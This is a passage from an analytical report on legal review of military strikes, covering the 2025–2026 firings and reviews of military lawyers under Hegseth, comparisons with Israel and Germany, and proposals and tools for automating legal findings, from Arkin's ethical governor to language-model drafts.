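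Dickinson's sample was small, and the lawyers were describing their own influence. She had no comparison group of similar units without lawyers, so the interviews can't show how many unlawful acts the lawyers prevented. They are better evidence of what lawyers rely on in a dispute. The leaders of the lawyers' hierarchy had also recently stood up to the White House over torture, an advantage whose effect the study could not test. If leaders don't support an objection, taking it to them may do the lawyer more harm than good.

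### When the order comes from above

Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate, argues that lawyers in tactical units are badly placed to stop misuse of the armed forces, however brave they are. He imagines the general commanding the 82nd Airborne Division in two situations. In the first, her own staff suggests that soldiers help a nearby city build a public park. Her lawyers work with that staff, so they check whether the plan complies with spending laws before she issues the order, and she can drop the plan if they object.

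In the second example, the commander receives an order to send armed patrols out with the local police. Her senior lawyer can raise it with the corps' lawyer, who can ask the lawyer at the next headquarters, and so on up to the Pentagon. If the legal adviser to whoever gave the order has already cleared it and the other lawyers agree, her lawyer will try to reassure her.

A commander who doubts that an order is lawful has few places to get legal advice. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime. Maurer thinks her command's lawyer should not advise her on whether to disobey, because she isn't his client and he might be helping her commit an offence. Military defence lawyers can't take her case until somebody has started proceedings against her. The judge advocates who help soldiers with wills and divorces have neither the experience nor the authority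 to advise her. So the best and perhaps only time to stop an unlawful order is before a superior issues it.

This may be partly too strict. Nobody has a duty to obey an unlawful order, so a lawyer who correctly tells the general that the order she received is unlawful isn't helping her commit an offence. Section 7037 also protects advice to commanders and makes no exception for orders from above. Maurer himself expects a real lawyer would probably advise her anyway. But that lawyer would be risking his career on being right, when the law presumes that orders are lawful.

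Most strikes are more like the park than the patrols. When the command's own staff nominates a target such as the warehouse, the lawyer receives the file before the commander has approved anything, so an objection embarrasses nobody. The boat strikes were more like the patrols because officials in Washington had already decided the main legal question.

Maurer also points out that no statute requires a tactical headquarters to have a lawyer. A determined secretary could remove all the lawyers from these headquarters with an administrative order, leaving no legal advice to protect from interference. He wants Congress to require lawyers in these units, as it already does in courts-martial.

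### February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of the Navy and the vice chief of the Air Force. The same evening he fired Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force.

Accounts differ on whether Hegseth fired the Navy's top lawyer. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reports that he fired the top lawyers of all three services. According to West, the Navy's top lawyer had retired early and left an acting successor. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, a critical essay in a newsletter on presidential power, adds that Hegseth made clear he would replace the acting successor too. This version is more detailed and would explain why other accounts report three firings.

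Hegseth said such lawyers could become "roadblocks" to the President's orders, and told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice". Commanders have long asked for lawyers who look for a lawful way to do the job, and a new secretary may reasonably want his own senior staff. But the accounts of the firings give no example of bad advice from either man. Berger is an odd example of an obstructive lawyer, since according to Maurer he was the legal adviser at the headquarters that oversaw the raid on Osama bin Laden.

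Hegseth changed how the Pentagon vets candidates for these posts, saying that the old process perpetuated the status quo. The new top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, Bobby Christine and Christopher Eason, came from the part-time forces rather than from careers as active-duty military lawyers. David Bligh became the first Marine to serve as the Navy's top lawyer. Executive Functions assumes that all three share Hegseth's views, but it infers this from who chose them. An outsider may also be less attached to his colleagues' habits and willing to say no. The Senate could have asked the three men about this, but it confirmed them by voice vote without hearings.

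The new men also had two stars where their predecessors had three. According to West, the services' top lawyers had two stars during the torture dispute, and a defence official recalled that a two-star general at a high-level meeting sits "against the wall" and can't get into some meetings at all. Congress required a third star in 2008 but dropped the requirement in its defence act for 2017, as part of a general cut in the number of generals and admirals. The reduction to two stars in 2025 was therefore legal, though the services had kept their top lawyers at three until then.

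West argues that the firings will lead lower-ranking lawyers to withhold their objections. This is plausible, and one judge advocate told CNN that the way forward was "to eat it and put your head down". The effect is very hard to measure because lawyers who decide not to object usually leave no record of it. The direct evidence so far consists of a few such remarks, most of them anonymous. Unlike the firings, a change to a software setting may not be public.

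### Six hundred lawyers

In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges in the Justice Department for renewable six-month terms. That would be 12 per cent of the services' roughly 5,000 active-duty lawyers if none came from the reserves. Reports differ on how many actually went. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, gives a total of roughly 600, including those lent as prosecutors. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, gives the number as dozens.

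Military lawyers went to Minnesota, Washington and Tennessee to work as prosecutors after civilian lawyers there had resigned. Military lawyers had long prosecuted civilians for offences on military bases, such as traffic violations, but the new cases had nothing to do with the military. In February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota held one of the lawyers in contempt because the government had repeatedly disobeyed court orders. The lawyer admitted that the case had been overlooked. He had never practised in a federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month.

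West believes both kinds of loan break the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law. Supporters in Congress say the lawyers are helping with homeland security. The loans affect strikes mainly by reducing the time lawyers have to review them. A legal office that has lost two of its ten lawyers may still send one to the targeting cell, but he will have less time to ask how old the satellite picture is.

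### The "ruthless" review

On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices. In a video, he complained that over twenty years the offices had grown "bloated" and "duplicative" and had blurred the lines of authority. He said lawyers whom commanders needed in the field were stuck doing civilian work.

The written order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), is much calmer in tone than the video. (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) In it, Hegseth recommends dividing legal work between the uniformed lawyers and the civilian general counsels. The uniformed lawyers would keep military justice and all operational matters, including the law of armed conflict. The general counsels would take contracts, property, patents, civilian staff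 and federal court cases. Each side, in coordination with the other, would issue "dispositive" opinions on its own subjects, which would settle the question.

Hegseth also required that every recommendation "preserve the statutory roles, functions, and independence" of the top uniformed lawyers. If the services follow the order as written, it could strengthen the position of the lawyer in the warehouse case. His superiors would make the final decisions within their service on the law of armed conflict, and his office would spend less time on land sales. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, told Defense One that he agreed with the basic complaint. He hoped the Pentagon would move judge advocates closer to commanders without cutting their numbers.

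A person inside the Pentagon's legal system told Defense One that the order's real purpose was probably to shift decisions to the general counsels, who are political appointees and so more responsive to the administration. The order would allow such a shift, since a service secretary may depart from the recommended division of work after consulting the lawyers on both sides. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, called the video hypocritical. In it, Hegseth complained that military lawyers did civilian work, seven months after he had approved lending 600 of them to the Justice Department.

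Staffing is a more practical problem, because the plan gives civilian lawyers more work just after the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce. The Navy told Defense One that the civilian staff of its legal corps had fallen from about 700 to roughly 550 in a year, while the number of uniformed lawyers had risen slightly, to about 1,030. Some offices have since received permission to rehire. If others can't, the civilian work will probably return to the judge advocates, whatever the order recommends.

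Two passages near the end of the order could affect military lawyers' independence. The first puts either the general counsel or the Judge Advocate General in charge of a lawyer's legal work and requires the lawyer's rating chain to reflect this. Depending on how the services apply it, this could reduce a commander's influence over his own lawyer's performance report. The second makes it possible again for a Judge Advocate General to hold three-star rank, if the service's secretary recommends it. Because the Judge Advocate General has to advise that secretary, the promotion could become a reward for advice the secretary finds convenient.

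The services had 45 days to report and six months to make any changes. At least one had submitted its plan by May, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), but the Pentagon declined to describe the findings. Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* also noted that the deadline had passed with no public result.

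### A second review, and a third?

On 8 May 2026 Hegseth ordered another review, this time by a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews. The panel has no end date and will send Hegseth interim reports on the whole military legal system, including legal advice to commanders.

The Military Justice Review Panel, which had 13 members, reported to Congress on the military's criminal law and delivered its first review in December 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon ordered it to stop work, and by the end of April its members had been told, without explanation, that their service had "concluded". Lepper accuses the Pentagon of taking oversight away from Congress and giving it to a panel of its own. The old panel dealt with courts-martial, so its closure did not remove a check on strikes.

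Hegseth wrote that the new review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the department's lawyers. The military legal system does have delays to fix. Ira Rushing, a National Guard judge advocate, told Military Times in *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) that the boards that correct military records take close to two years to clear their backlogs. But those delays are not evidence that lawyers slow down decisions in battle, and Lepper says that Hegseth has not offered any.

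Retired General Joseph Votel, who once ran Central Command, also disagrees with Hegseth. In a speech at a judge advocates' association's awards dinner, Votel (2026) argued from his own experience that legal advice enables operations. Nobody would expect him to argue the opposite to that audience, but he had spent years receiving military lawyers' advice.

In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year before the end of his term. His post is closer to actual strikes than a Judge Advocate General's. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) describes his exit as one of a series of early departures by senior officers. Widmar told Rutledge that he was leaving for personal reasons after living apart from his wife for two years. Nothing in her report contradicts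 him, so his departure is weak evidence of pressure on lawyers.

For 55 years, the Air Force's Judge Advocate General had answered questions from lawyers in the field with written opinions, which other lawyers could consult as precedents. General Eason then rescinded them all, effective 1 September 2026. Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*, published both the Air Force's explanation and the message to its lawyers. A spokesman said that lawyers could still use the opinions as "persuasive" authority, but the message barred them from citing or relying on the opinions in advice to commanders, and allowed their use only as historical background.

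The Air Force fairly points out that many of the opinions refer to rules that no longer exist, and it had published none since 2021. Most concerned matters such as promotions, discharges and complaints, so few strike decisions will depend on them. But a junior lawyer arguing with a colonel can use precedent to show that the answer was the same ten years ago under a different general. Without precedent, the colonel may suspect that the answer is only the lawyer's opinion.

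*Pentagon Reducing Rank of Top Military Commission Lawyers* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that in October Hegseth also ordered lower ranks, starting in January, for the two top lawyers in the military commissions at Guantanamo Bay. These lawyers work on trials and do not review strikes.

On 4 November 2026 the Pentagon published an article in which an official discussed a "forthcoming" review of the military legal system. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) records the title and date. The forthcoming review may be the May panel's work or a third review. Either way, the Pentagon was announcing a review nearly eight months after the "ruthless" review began and almost two months after the deadline for the changes the "ruthless" review was meant to produce.

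### What Congress has done

Congress has added a small protection against removal. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Secretary to notify Congress and give a reason within five days after a Judge Advocate General's removal takes effect. Executive Functions calls this very weak, and it would not have kept Berger or Plummer in their posts. But it puts a reason on record, which Congress can check against other evidence. The rule covers only the top military lawyers, so a commander can still ask for a new lawyer without Congress hearing about it.

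In June 2026 Republicans on a House committee removed a provision that would have limited the use of judge advocates in civilian jobs. The Senate's version of the defence bill included a milder provision by Senator Elizabeth Warren, with support from both parties. It would have Congress's auditors examine whether lending judge advocates to civilian jobs was harming readiness and morale, according to Novelly (2026), in *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*.

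West wants Congress to go further and forbid the removal of a Judge Advocate General without good cause. The President's lawyers would probably object that a commander in chief must be able to dismiss his generals, and a bad Judge Advocate General would become harder to remove. West also proposes giving each Judge Advocate General sole control over the postings and careers of the lawyers in their service. This would protect the lawyer in the warehouse case from an angry commander. But it would also give more power to the current three Judge Advocates General, whom critics say Hegseth chose for their loyalty. The proposal makes sense only if the rules on choosing and removing Judge Advocates General come first.

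### Israel and Germany

Israel's military lawyers have stronger formal protection than American ones because their opinions are binding and they have a separate chain of command. Even so, the police arrested a former Military Advocate General in November 2025.

Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi had resigned days earlier, after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video from the Sde Teiman detention camp. The video appeared to show soldiers abusing a Palestinian detainee, and military prosecutors later charged five reservists. She said she had released it to answer false attacks on those prosecutors, whom many politicians and protesters had accused of betraying the troops. The police suspected her of offences including fraud, breach of trust and obstructing justice.

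Leaking evidence from a criminal case is a serious matter for a chief prosecutor, and the police would have had reason to investigate under any government, so this isn't simply a case of a government punishing a lawyer for her advice. The arrest also had nothing to do with a strike. But the affair let Defence Minister Israel Katz choose her successor, and he picked a lawyer from outside the military's legal corps. It also shows a weakness in having one officer oversee both the prosecution of soldiers and legal rulings on targets. Her office's decisions to prosecute soldiers had made her enemies, and the scandal that followed damaged the office's authority.

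Germany's military legal advisers are civilian civil servants qualified to be judges, and on legal questions they answer to senior legal advisers, not to the commander. This makes it harder for a German colonel than for an American one to ruin a lawyer's chances of promotion. These safeguards didn't protect the people on the sandbank at Kunduz, because Colonel Klein apparently never asked a legal adviser before ordering the strike.

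A lawyer needs more than civilian status to be independent. German legal advisers are civilians with permanent posts, so a minister who dislikes their advice can't simply fire them. The Pentagon's general counsels are also civilians, but the President chooses them and can dismiss them at will.

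## How legal checks are turned into software

Concern about promotion can't influence legal review software. The software is also fast, and a copy can run in every command post, including those too small to have a lawyer. But somebody has to write its rules or choose the text it learns from, and those choices can settle a legal question years before there is a target.

Automated legal review uses software to produce a finding on whether a proposed strike complies with the law or the rules of engagement. Engineers can write the rules into the program as fixed conditions. They can also have a large language model, an AI system trained on text and able to write in ordinary language, draft the finding from the target file. Other tools only sort the material and leave the finding to a lawyer.

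### The ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It takes its name from the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The governor is a program between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that fires, and it can block the shot. The US Army paid for the work, and the team built a prototype that ran in a simulator. In simplified form, the procedure is:

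1. Continue only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and the attack is militarily necessary.
2. Compare the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold fixed before the mission. Below the threshold, hold fire and look for more information.
3. Check every prohibition in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If one applies, block the shot and report which one.
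4. Check whether any rule or order requires the attack. If none does, hold fire.
5. Start with the most effective weapon and find the firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to its surroundings. If the harm is still too high for a target of that importance, try the next weapon. If no weapon passes, hold fire.
6. Fire, and report.

Each prohibition is a short logical statement. One of the team's examples blocks an attack if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The team stored the laws of war in a permanent memory, which nobody could change without a second person's permission, and each mission's rules of engagement in a temporary one.

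Suppose a headquarters used this procedure for the warehouse, and its intelligence staff were 85 per cent sure that the building held rockets. The strike would go on to the next step if the threshold were 80 per cent, but would stop if it were 90 per cent. The American instruction requires "reasonable certainty", which could mean either threshold.

The clinic comes up at step 3. The programmer could write a version of the landmark rule for hospitals, but would have to choose what distance counts as "close", because the law doesn't give one. If the distance is 150 feet, the program blocks the strike at any hour, even if the clinic is empty. If it is 100 feet, the rule doesn't apply to the clinic, because its nearest wall is 120 feet from the point of impact.

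Step 4 doesn't suit a headquarters well, because rules of engagement mostly permit attacks rather than require them. The staff would have to enter the commander's own order as the obligation, so the check would confirm only that the commander wanted the strike.

For step 5, suppose the programmer allows up to 10 casualties for a target this important. At noon, the large bomb fails with an estimated 40 casualties and the small bomb passes with 4, so the program approves the small bomb. A lawyer should object, because dropping the same bomb after dark would destroy the same 200 rockets with an estimated 1 casualty, and waiting has no drawback. Arkin's procedure searches weapons and firing positions but not times of day, which is reasonable for a robot already facing its target. A programmer could easily add time of day, but nobody has a complete list of precautions, and the next case may call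 for a warning, a low pass by an aircraft or one more question to the informant.

Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes targets can be recognized accurately, which they expected technology to make possible eventually. The governor would probably not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, since the people who chose the building would have entered it as a military target.

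### Harm divided by advantage

Step 5 passes over the hardest question, which is when harm is "too high". Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, turn it into a formula. Theirs is a design on paper, and they make no claim that anyone could build all of it today. An attack is lawful if

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p

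where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. They leave the value of p open. For the warehouse, the casualty estimate can stand for harm and the number of rockets destroyed for advantage:

| Invented example | Casualties | Rockets destroyed | Casualties per rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 40 | 300 | 0.133 |
| Small bomb by day | 4 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Large bomb at night | 5 | 300 | 0.017 |
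| Small bomb at night | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |

If p is 0.2, all four attacks are lawful. If it is 0.1, only the large bomb by day is unlawful. At 0.018, the small bomb by day is unlawful too, and at 0.01, only the small bomb at night is lawful. The treaty gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

Counting rockets works only when every target is a store of similar rockets, and comparing the warehouse with a bridge or a command post requires a common scale. Kwik and colleagues propose that people score many possible outcomes for military advantage, danger to civilian life and other values. A machine-learning program would then learn to predict the scores for new outcomes. The legal tests would stay as explicit formulas, so an investigator could see which ones an attack passed.

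This makes the division transparent, which is the easy part to check. An investigator would more likely want to know why the warehouse scored 300 and not 100. The machine-learning program produces that number based on the opinions of whoever did the scoring, who might be lawyers, intelligence officers or contractors.

Another formula, for the duty to minimise harm, selects the option with the least harm per unit of advantage, which here is the small bomb at night. It would select the same bomb even if the 100 surviving rockets were certain to hit the city. Kwik and colleagues recognise that a commander may reject a precaution that gives up too much advantage, and they include a separate test for the commander's goals. If the goal is to destroy at least 250 rockets, the small bomb fails the goal test, and the large bomb at night fails the minimising test because the program compares it with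 the small bomb. Taken literally, the design rejects every option, including one that a sensible lawyer would clear. Running the goal test first would fix this, but someone would have to notice the fault before a strike depended on it, and each rule looks correct when read alone.

### Rules with exceptions

Many military rules have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, a clinic loses its protection if fighters misuse the building, but normally only after a warning. In ordinary code, each new exception can force the programmer to rewrite the earlier rules. Logicians have developed languages that avoid this, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

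DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called CODORD for getting such rules into computers. *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Grosof, 2024), gives an example of a military order in logical code. The code lets a Major Kinjay airdrop equipment packages, on a Colonel Smith's authority, if Operation Blue Falcon goes ahead. It also limits the drop to one numbered map sector, a restriction that the English version in the same slides doesn't mention. The restriction may come from another part of the order, but a lawyer comparing the two versions couldn't tell whether the programmer had added it or the English sentence had left it out.

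Experts currently write this code by hand. Grosof estimates that each statement costs roughly $100 to $10,000 and takes days or months of work before it runs correctly. At that rate, rules of engagement with 200 statements would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. The code might also be out of date before the programmers finished, since commanders change their rules during a campaign, as Deptula did over northern Iraq.

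CODORD is meant to reduce this cost. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, limits the research to translating English into logic, which DARPA wanted language models to do. It offered up to $2 million for each project over two years. By the end, software should generate 80 per cent of the logical statements automatically, and the results should be at least as accurate as the experts' handwritten code and take no more of people's time. The call leaves the reasoning to existing programs because in 2024 DARPA considered language models "fundamentally limited" in how reliably they could reason. They have improved a great deal since, but a separate logic program still has one advantage for a lawyer, since it can list every rule it used to reach a conclusion.

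The programme's web page, DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity*, lists applying rules of engagement as conditions change as one of the uses. The published research seems to be about civilian matters, and none of the six papers on the page has targeting or rules of engagement in its title. One of them, *DeonticBench* (2026), tests models on rules such as those for federal taxes, airline baggage and housing. The best models got fewer than half of its hardest tax cases right. Tax law is in some ways an easier subject than targeting, because a tax return has a correct final figure.

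In August 2025 the defence contractor RTX announced that its research arm, BBN, had won a CODORD contract. Intelligence Community News' *RTX BBN Technologies awarded DARPPA CODORD contract* describes a planned tool that turns regulations into executable logic with a person involved in the process. According to ExecutiveBiz, RTX sees a use for such tools where personnel can't reach an expert. That would include the brigade commander whose lawyer is in the rear. But without a lawyer, the commander would be badly placed to notice if the tool had translated a rule wrongly.

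### What a program can look up

Some of the questions about the warehouse can be answered just by checking a record or comparing two numbers. The rest require a person's judgement, even if that person exercised it while writing the program.

| Question | What the program does | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clinic on the no-strike list? | Looks it up | A correct record |
| Is the satellite picture recent enough? | Compares 60 days with the 90-day limit | Any news of changes since |
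| Who must approve the strike? | Compares the casualty estimate with the cut-off of 10 | A sound estimate |
| Does the building hold rockets? | Combines the reports into a probability | How sure is sure enough |
| Is the harm excessive? | Divides harm by advantage | The scores and the value of p |
| Could the attacker do less harm? | Compares the options on a list | The list, and how much risk to accept by waiting |

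The 90 days and the cut-off of 10 aren't in the law either, but senior officials set them as policy, and the staff can look them up. The government could set p in the same way, which would at least make a named official responsible for it. It probably wouldn't want to, because an official value for p would show how many civilian casualties the United States accepts for a given military gain. The Pentagon has already dropped its casualty cut-off, which revealed much less. But the software needs a value for p, so the choice may fall to a contractor and stay hidden.

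### Tools that prepare the file

In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* (2019), Coppersmith proposed that the Air Force train a legal AI on its records of past missions, including more than 20,000 combat sorties a year over Iraq and Syria from 2015 to 2017. He was a judge advocate in the Air Force reserve who also ran a software company, and he thought human lawyers would be too slow for weapons that choose their own targets. The software would use the outcome of each sortie and the rules of engagement in force at the time to learn how the rules worked in practice, then apply them to new missions. A change in the rules could then reach every weapon in the war zone at once.

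Software trained on mission records would learn from what the forces did, lawful or not. The records would contain few refusals, because nobody flies a sortie against a target that a lawyer has rejected. Talon Anvil, the secret unit that reportedly claimed self-defence for nearly all its strikes, was also working in Syria in those years. If its missions were in the data, the software could learn to treat almost anything as self-defence. Before the software was trained, lawyers would have to review thousands of missions and mark the wrong legal judgements, often without knowing who had died.

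Coppersmith worried that if the AI gave an unexpected answer, airmen wouldn't know whether it was a clever solution or a mistake, and he wrote that they would need "faith" in it. He wanted human lawyers to check and refine the software, and the software to refer exceptional cases to people, which it can do only if it recognises them as exceptional.

In January 2022 the Air Force gave VISIMO, a Pittsburgh company working with the military academy at West Point, a contract for a more modest tool, a legal assistant for use-of-force decisions, according to Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates*. The tool would analyse the text and images in target files to help judge advocates review them faster. Law-of-war specialists at West Point, including Michael Schmitt, advised on the design. VISIMO (2022) called the lawyers' manual review a "bottleneck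 that endangers the Warfighter." The award covered only the first phase, in which the military pays to find out whether an idea is feasible, and the company was still looking for partners for the second, so the contract isn't evidence that the Air Force ever received the tool.

For the warehouse, a tool of this kind might condense the whole file into a page of key facts for the lawyer: one informant, a picture 60 days old, a clinic 120 feet away. The lawyer would still make the finding. The main danger is what the page leaves out. Suppose the file contains three reports of rockets in the warehouse, but two of them merely repeat the informant's. If the tool lists all three without tracing where they came from, the lawyer will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A good tool could also point out gaps that a tired lawyer could easily miss at the end of a long file, such as the lack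 of a recent count of the people in the clinic at night.

In June 2026 the Air Force asked small companies for AI to help the legal office of its Washington district. The notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes*, covers sorting documents, searching evidence, forecasting cases and overseeing contracts. The Air Force hopes to cut processing delays by 50 to 70 per cent. The notice doesn't mention targeting, though the phrase "operational legal support scenarios" appears once in a description of test data. An office that deals with courts-martial and contracts in the capital has little reason to buy targeting software, but another part of the Air Force may be buying it, perhaps in secret.

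### A language model that writes the finding

Developers who use a language model don't have to write a formula for proportionality. They give the model the target file, the casualty estimate, the relevant law, the rules of engagement and an instruction, such as to identify and explain any legal objection. The model then uses patterns it learned in training to generate, word by word, a finding that looks like a lawyer's memorandum.

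A good model could well advise waiting for dark in the warehouse case, as a sensible lawyer would, since the file contains all the facts needed. It might also point out that the case depends on a single informant. This is an advantage over Arkin's procedure, because no programmer would have had to think of informants or nightfall in advance.

The finding still depends on how accurate and complete the file is. If an analyst's summary leaves out when the trucks are coming, the model is less likely to recommend waiting, and the memorandum will read just as smoothly. If nobody has recorded the clinic's new maternity ward, the model will probably repeat the estimate of 5. A lawyer with the same file would have the same problem, but could telephone the intelligence officer. Developers could let the model send questions too, as long as somebody is there to answer them.

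The model also has an implicit value of p, although nobody chose it. Developers can estimate it by changing the file a little at a time. In an invented example, they raise the night-time estimate from 5 in steps of 5, and the finding changes to an objection between 20 and 25. For 300 rockets, that puts the limit at about 0.07 or 0.08 casualties per rocket. They then move the description of the clinic from the first page of the file to the last, and the change comes between 30 and 35. The limit should depend on the target's value, but not on the order of the pages. Anyone who wanted to rely on such a model would need to run tests like these, and repeat each one because a model can give different answers to the same question.

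The instruction can change the finding too. A model told to look for objections may find one in a file that it would clear if told to explain why the strike is lawful. Rewriting the instruction is much easier than replacing a lawyer, and it affects every strike that goes through the software. The model's written reasons may not reveal the instruction's influence, since a model can argue persuasively for either conclusion.

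Engineers can combine the methods. A language model could extract the distances, dates and sources from the file, and fixed rules could use them to decide the case. An investigator could then see which rule decided it. But if the model recorded the clinic's distance as 1,200 feet instead of 120, the rules would approve using the large bomb at noon, and the explanation would show no error in the reasoning.

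### Does the Pentagon's software check the law?

The American armed forces may already have software that makes legal findings. The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. In late March 2026, The Week reported that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, repeated this in an opinion piece. The Week mostly summarises other publications, so the claim probably started elsewhere.

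More detailed accounts of Maven don't confirm it. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack, including the munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute that also saw unpublished Palantir documents. Those documents list six basic capabilities, including target management, strike planning, object recognition and generative AI. The only legal work CSIS describes concerns sharing intelligence with allies. Maven tracks what foreign partners may see, with the help of a "policy library" that runs on a language model. A journalist might have heard of this library and mistaken it for a legal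 review of strikes, but that is a guess.

The documents don't rule out a legal function either, since they present the list as incomplete. They also describe Maven Logic, a tool that lets users build their own functions around a language model without writing code. A legal office could use it to make a program that reads target files and drafts findings, and outsiders might never hear about it. There is good public evidence that someone could build an automated legal review inside Maven, but the only public evidence that anyone has done so is a second-hand press report.

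A legal office that did so would also have to repeat all its tests whenever the model changed, because a new model might flag the warehouse strike at 12 casualties where the old one flagged it at 25. Maven's language features ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon disputed Anthropic's limits on how it could use Claude, and told its suppliers to remove the model from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

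### A column for the lawyer

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for a target-management program, describes a screen with a column for each stage of work on a target. The target moves from one column to the next as the work proceeds. An imagery analyst, for instance, might see only the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Authorised users can rename the stages and set which approvals a sensitive target needs. The program logs every change, warns users when intelligence is getting old and can show nearby places that are on the no-strike list.

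The brochure doesn't mention lawyers, but a headquarters could add a column for legal review and let only judge advocates move a target out of it. Unlike the table tennis paddles in Baghdad, this would record who cleared the strike and when. It would record the reasons only if the headquarters required them. A program that writes legal findings could also do the review in that column, and the target would move along the screen in the same way.

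Whether the warehouse reached that column would depend on how someone had defined sensitive targets in the settings. If the definition relied on the no-strike list and the clinic was missing from it, the warehouse would look like an isolated building and might go straight to the commander. CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, in which a user selects a target, compares aircraft by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike. The description includes no legal stage, though a demonstration would probably leave out slow steps.

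The armed forces can also choose how many approvals to keep. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that Palantir representatives described a system to him in May 2026 in which a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. They said each military decides how far to automate within the law. In one example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. A lawyer could have reviewed the target before the message was sent, but the software did not need that review to work.

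## How well people and machines judge whether a strike is lawful

A commander deciding whether to rely on legal review software needs to know how often the software and lawyers each get the law wrong. Although lawyers have advised on strikes for 35 years, there is little evidence of how often they are wrong. The armed forces keep proposed targets and their lawyers' objections secret, so researchers have mostly tested people on invented cases.

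### How many casualties are too many?

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind and published it in the European Journal of International Law as *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They asked 289 scholars of the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 ordinary Americans how much harm to civilians would be acceptable in each of two wartime scenarios.

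The researchers tested, among other things, whether people's answers changed when a relevant fact changed, and whether experts agreed with one another. Academics and officers adjusted their answers well, while laypeople did not. Experts in both groups could tell that one attack was harder to justify than another, but they could not agree on where the limit lay.

According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. This finding calls for caution, partly because one author works at the institute and another helped to write the Israeli army's ethical code. The main reason is that filling in a questionnaire is very different from approving a strike, so the answers don't show which army is more careful in battle. The study also tested officers and academics in general, and judge advocates who have trained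 together and work under the same policies may agree more closely.

Converting military value into permitted casualties would require a factor, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The factor is much the same as p, the limit that Kwik and colleagues left open in their formula. The researchers had hoped that experts would supply it.

Disagreement among lawyers is a problem for anyone who wants to train or test a machine on the correct answer. Suppose five lawyers read the warehouse file and each names the highest number of civilian casualties they would accept for destroying the 300 rockets. Their answers are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60. If the strike is expected to cause 5 civilian casualties, four of the five would clear it, and if it is expected to cause 40, four would object. At 12, three would object and two would clear it. A program that copies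 the majority would then object, which two of the lawyers would consider a mistake. A program that uses the average limit, about 19, would clear the same strike, but without the lawyer who said 60, the average would be about 9 and the program would object. The developer's method of combining the answers can therefore determine whether the program clears a strike.

Developers can avoid the disagreement by writing the answers themselves. *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) describes a program trained by a method that keeps the better of many candidate solutions and recombines them. The program classified attacks with high accuracy "within the deterministic rule sets". This means it learned the rules it was given, but lawyers could still reject those rules.

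Some of a reviewer's judgements can be marked right or wrong even when experts disagree on how many casualties are acceptable. A reviewer who clears a strike at 20 expected casualties should not object to the same strike at 10, and should notice when waiting for dark would reduce the harm. Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security and democracy, similarly thinks the law on proportionality should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards.

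### Models that choose targets

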